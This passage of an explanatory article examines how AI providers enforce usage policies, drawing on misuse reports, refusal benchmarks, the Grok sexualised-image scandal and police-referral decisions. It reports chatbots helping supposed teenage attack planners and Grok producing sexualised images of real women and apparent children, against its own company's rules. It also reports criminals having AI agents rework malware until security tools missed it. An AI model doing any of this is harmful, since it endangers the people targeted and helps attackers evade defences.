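Reports of child abuse material have risen too. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. A year earlier, when it was looking only for known images, it reported 613 pieces of content. It has since added a classifier for new images, which accounted for 2,018 of the latest reports, so at least part of the increase comes from better detection. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same six months. The difference doesn't mean ChatGPT is more dangerous than Claude, because OpenAI has many more users and a company that searches harder will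 find more.

Threat reports give detail that the totals lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents.

In one case, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They had AI agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until the products could no longer detect it. They also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

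Another group of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Attackers also used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key makes enforcement harder because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, who may lose access when the provider closes the account.

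These cases show that Anthropic investigates serious misuse and acts on it, but often after the damage is done. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical. Nobody outside the company can tell how many similar operations it missed. Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities. Those models have stricter safeguards, which may explain this, but people had also had less time to misuse them.

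Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. The company chose accounts it had enough detail about, so the study is better evidence of what attackers do with Claude than of how many attackers use it.

### Do models refuse what the policies forbid?

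Providers ban users after they break the rules, but a model can prevent a violation by refusing the request. AIR-Bench, a test that Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to measure refusals against written rules. The researchers drew 314 kinds of risk from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, wrote 5,694 prompts covering them, and measured how often models declined. Refusal rates varied widely, with Claude models among the highest and Databricks' DBRX Instruct the lowest. Bo Li, one of the researchers, noted that some models didn't comply with their own developer's policy.

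*SpecEval*, a 2025 study of whether models follow their developers' published guidelines, tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from those guidelines. It used the developers' own models as judges, which is a modest standard because a company's model should at least satisfy a judge from the same company. Compliance still differed by up to 20% between providers. However, these guidelines describe how a model should behave and overlap only partly with the rules for users.

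In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published tests in which researchers posed as teenagers planning attacks and asked ten chatbots about targets and weapons. Eight of the ten usually helped, while Claude was the most reliable at discouraging the supposed attacker. Every large provider forbids using its models to plan attacks, so it is hard to attribute the result to disagreement about the rules.

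But a model that answers a forbidden request hasn't always failed. OpenAI bans political campaigning, yet a leaflet in favour of a new bus lane looks the same whether a candidate or a politics student asked for it. If ChatGPT refused both, it would deny the student legitimate help. OpenAI can instead look for accounts that produce thousands of leaflets for one party. Refusal tests are most informative about requests that are harmful whoever makes them, such as a request for instructions to build a nerve agent.

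### When Grok broke its own company's rules

In late December 2025, X, xAI's social network, added a button that let users edit pictures with Grok, including photos that other people had posted. Users began replying to women's pictures with requests to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the people in the pictures were children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center didn't check the original photos, so its total may include pictures that were already revealing and edits that the person pictured had requested. The *New York Times* used a different method and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

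xAI's policy already banned sexualising children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner". The company could argue that a bikini isn't pornography, but many of the pictures went further, and no such argument was available for the children.

X first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, though other people could still use Grok's separate app. The British government called this insulting to victims because it turned an abusive feature into a premium one. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters later asked Grok to alter photos of themselves and colleagues, often telling it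 that the person hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 first attempts.

Governments moved faster than they usually do with AI.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI |
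| 26 January | European Commission | Opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Searched X's French offices in a wider investigation |

Later in the year SpaceXSI and Anthropic added explicit bans on such images to their policies, and the EU banned systems that produce them.

A provider can normally threaten to cut off a deployer whose product breaks the rules. In the Grok scandal, the same company had built the model, designed the button and run the network, so nobody further up the chain could cut it off, and the pressure had to come from the public and regulators. A missing clause didn't cause the scandal, though clearer clauses will help with borderline pictures. Detection wasn't the difficulty either, because Grok was posting the images publicly on the company's own network.

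### When a provider should call the police

Closing an account may not protect the people its user wants to hurt. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user after its systems flagged the user's conversations about gun violence. Some employees wanted to alert the police, but the company decided that the case didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then discovered that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban. It told the Canadian government that under its revised criteria it would have referred the original account to the police.

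In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI still gives an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" as its reason for notifying law enforcement. But it now applies the test more flexibly, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious harm in more detail, using structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. OpenAI handles most bans for violence without involving anyone else.

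The law often lets the company decide whether to report a user to the authorities. American law allows online services to hand over a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but they have no general duty to do so, though they must report child abuse material. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Anthropic accepts that certain features of its Claude app fall under the act, but it is less clear that a private conversation with a chatbot does.

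A legal precedent for a broader duty comes from psychotherapy. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI has a transcript, which may come from a frightened teenager, a novelist or a man whose anger at his brother will soon pass.

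Calling the police too readily can also harm people. An armed visit can endanger someone in a mental-health crisis, and people with violent thoughts may stop talking about them if they expect a police visit. These are good reasons for a high threshold, but they don't justify waiting until a user has a complete plan. A user who spends several days describing shooting people, and has access to guns, may warrant a referral even without naming a date.

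Providers could make their decisions to refer users to police easier to judge by publishing how many people they refer and how often police find a real threat. OpenAI reports receiving 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, but that figure does not include the cases it referred to the authorities itself. It could publish the number of referrals too without identifying anyone.

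### Deterrence or a transfer of blame

Supporters of acceptable-use policies can argue that the policies are useful even when enforcement is patchy. Law-abiding companies will avoid building forbidden products, though nobody can count the products that were never built. A policy also lets the provider stop a suspected fraudster quickly, without proving a crime. If it had no policy, a provider that closed a paying customer's account over suspicious messages might face a claim for breach of contract.

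The ban figures support the second argument much better than the first. Each justified ban shows that the provider had grounds to act, but also that the policy had failed to deter someone, such as the Russian spies, who were unlikely to be deterred by a written rule.

Critics see the policies mainly as a way to make users responsible for the provider's product. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service's terms and resolved their disagreements with a third person.

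All six services disclaimed any guarantee of quality or accuracy, even to paying customers. They also made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, and users who fail to do so can lose their accounts. Yet users have no control over how the model works and little information about it. Pandit and colleagues conclude that consumers have duties they can't fulfil without breaking the terms, and that the imbalance may be unfair under EU consumer law.

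A teacher might ask a chatbot for a short biography of a local councillor to print in the school newsletter, and get one that includes a made-up fraud conviction. The terms make the teacher responsible for the false biography, even though the request was proper and only the provider could have trained the model to make such errors less often.

Providers can reply that they don't know what users intend or will do with an answer. The teacher could have checked the conviction before printing it, but the provider never saw the newsletter. Contracts can't remove every legal duty. European courts can strike out unfair terms. Under EU product-liability rules for products sold from 9 December 2026, a company can't use its terms to escape liability when defective software injures a consumer. Pandit and colleagues studied the terms as written, and companies may apply them less harshly.

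The reply works well for deliberate misuse. A person who asks for a phishing email has chosen to break the rules and should answer for it. It works less well for the teacher, who would have to go to court to find out which clauses were void. An invented conviction would also damage the councillor's reputation, and the product-liability rules don't cover that kind of injury.

A fairer contract would make users responsible for what they request and what they decide to publish, and providers responsible for harmful material that nobody asked for. Users and xAI would share responsibility for the Grok pictures. The users who asked for them should lose their accounts, but xAI could not put all the blame on those users, because it built the button, supplied the model and published the results.
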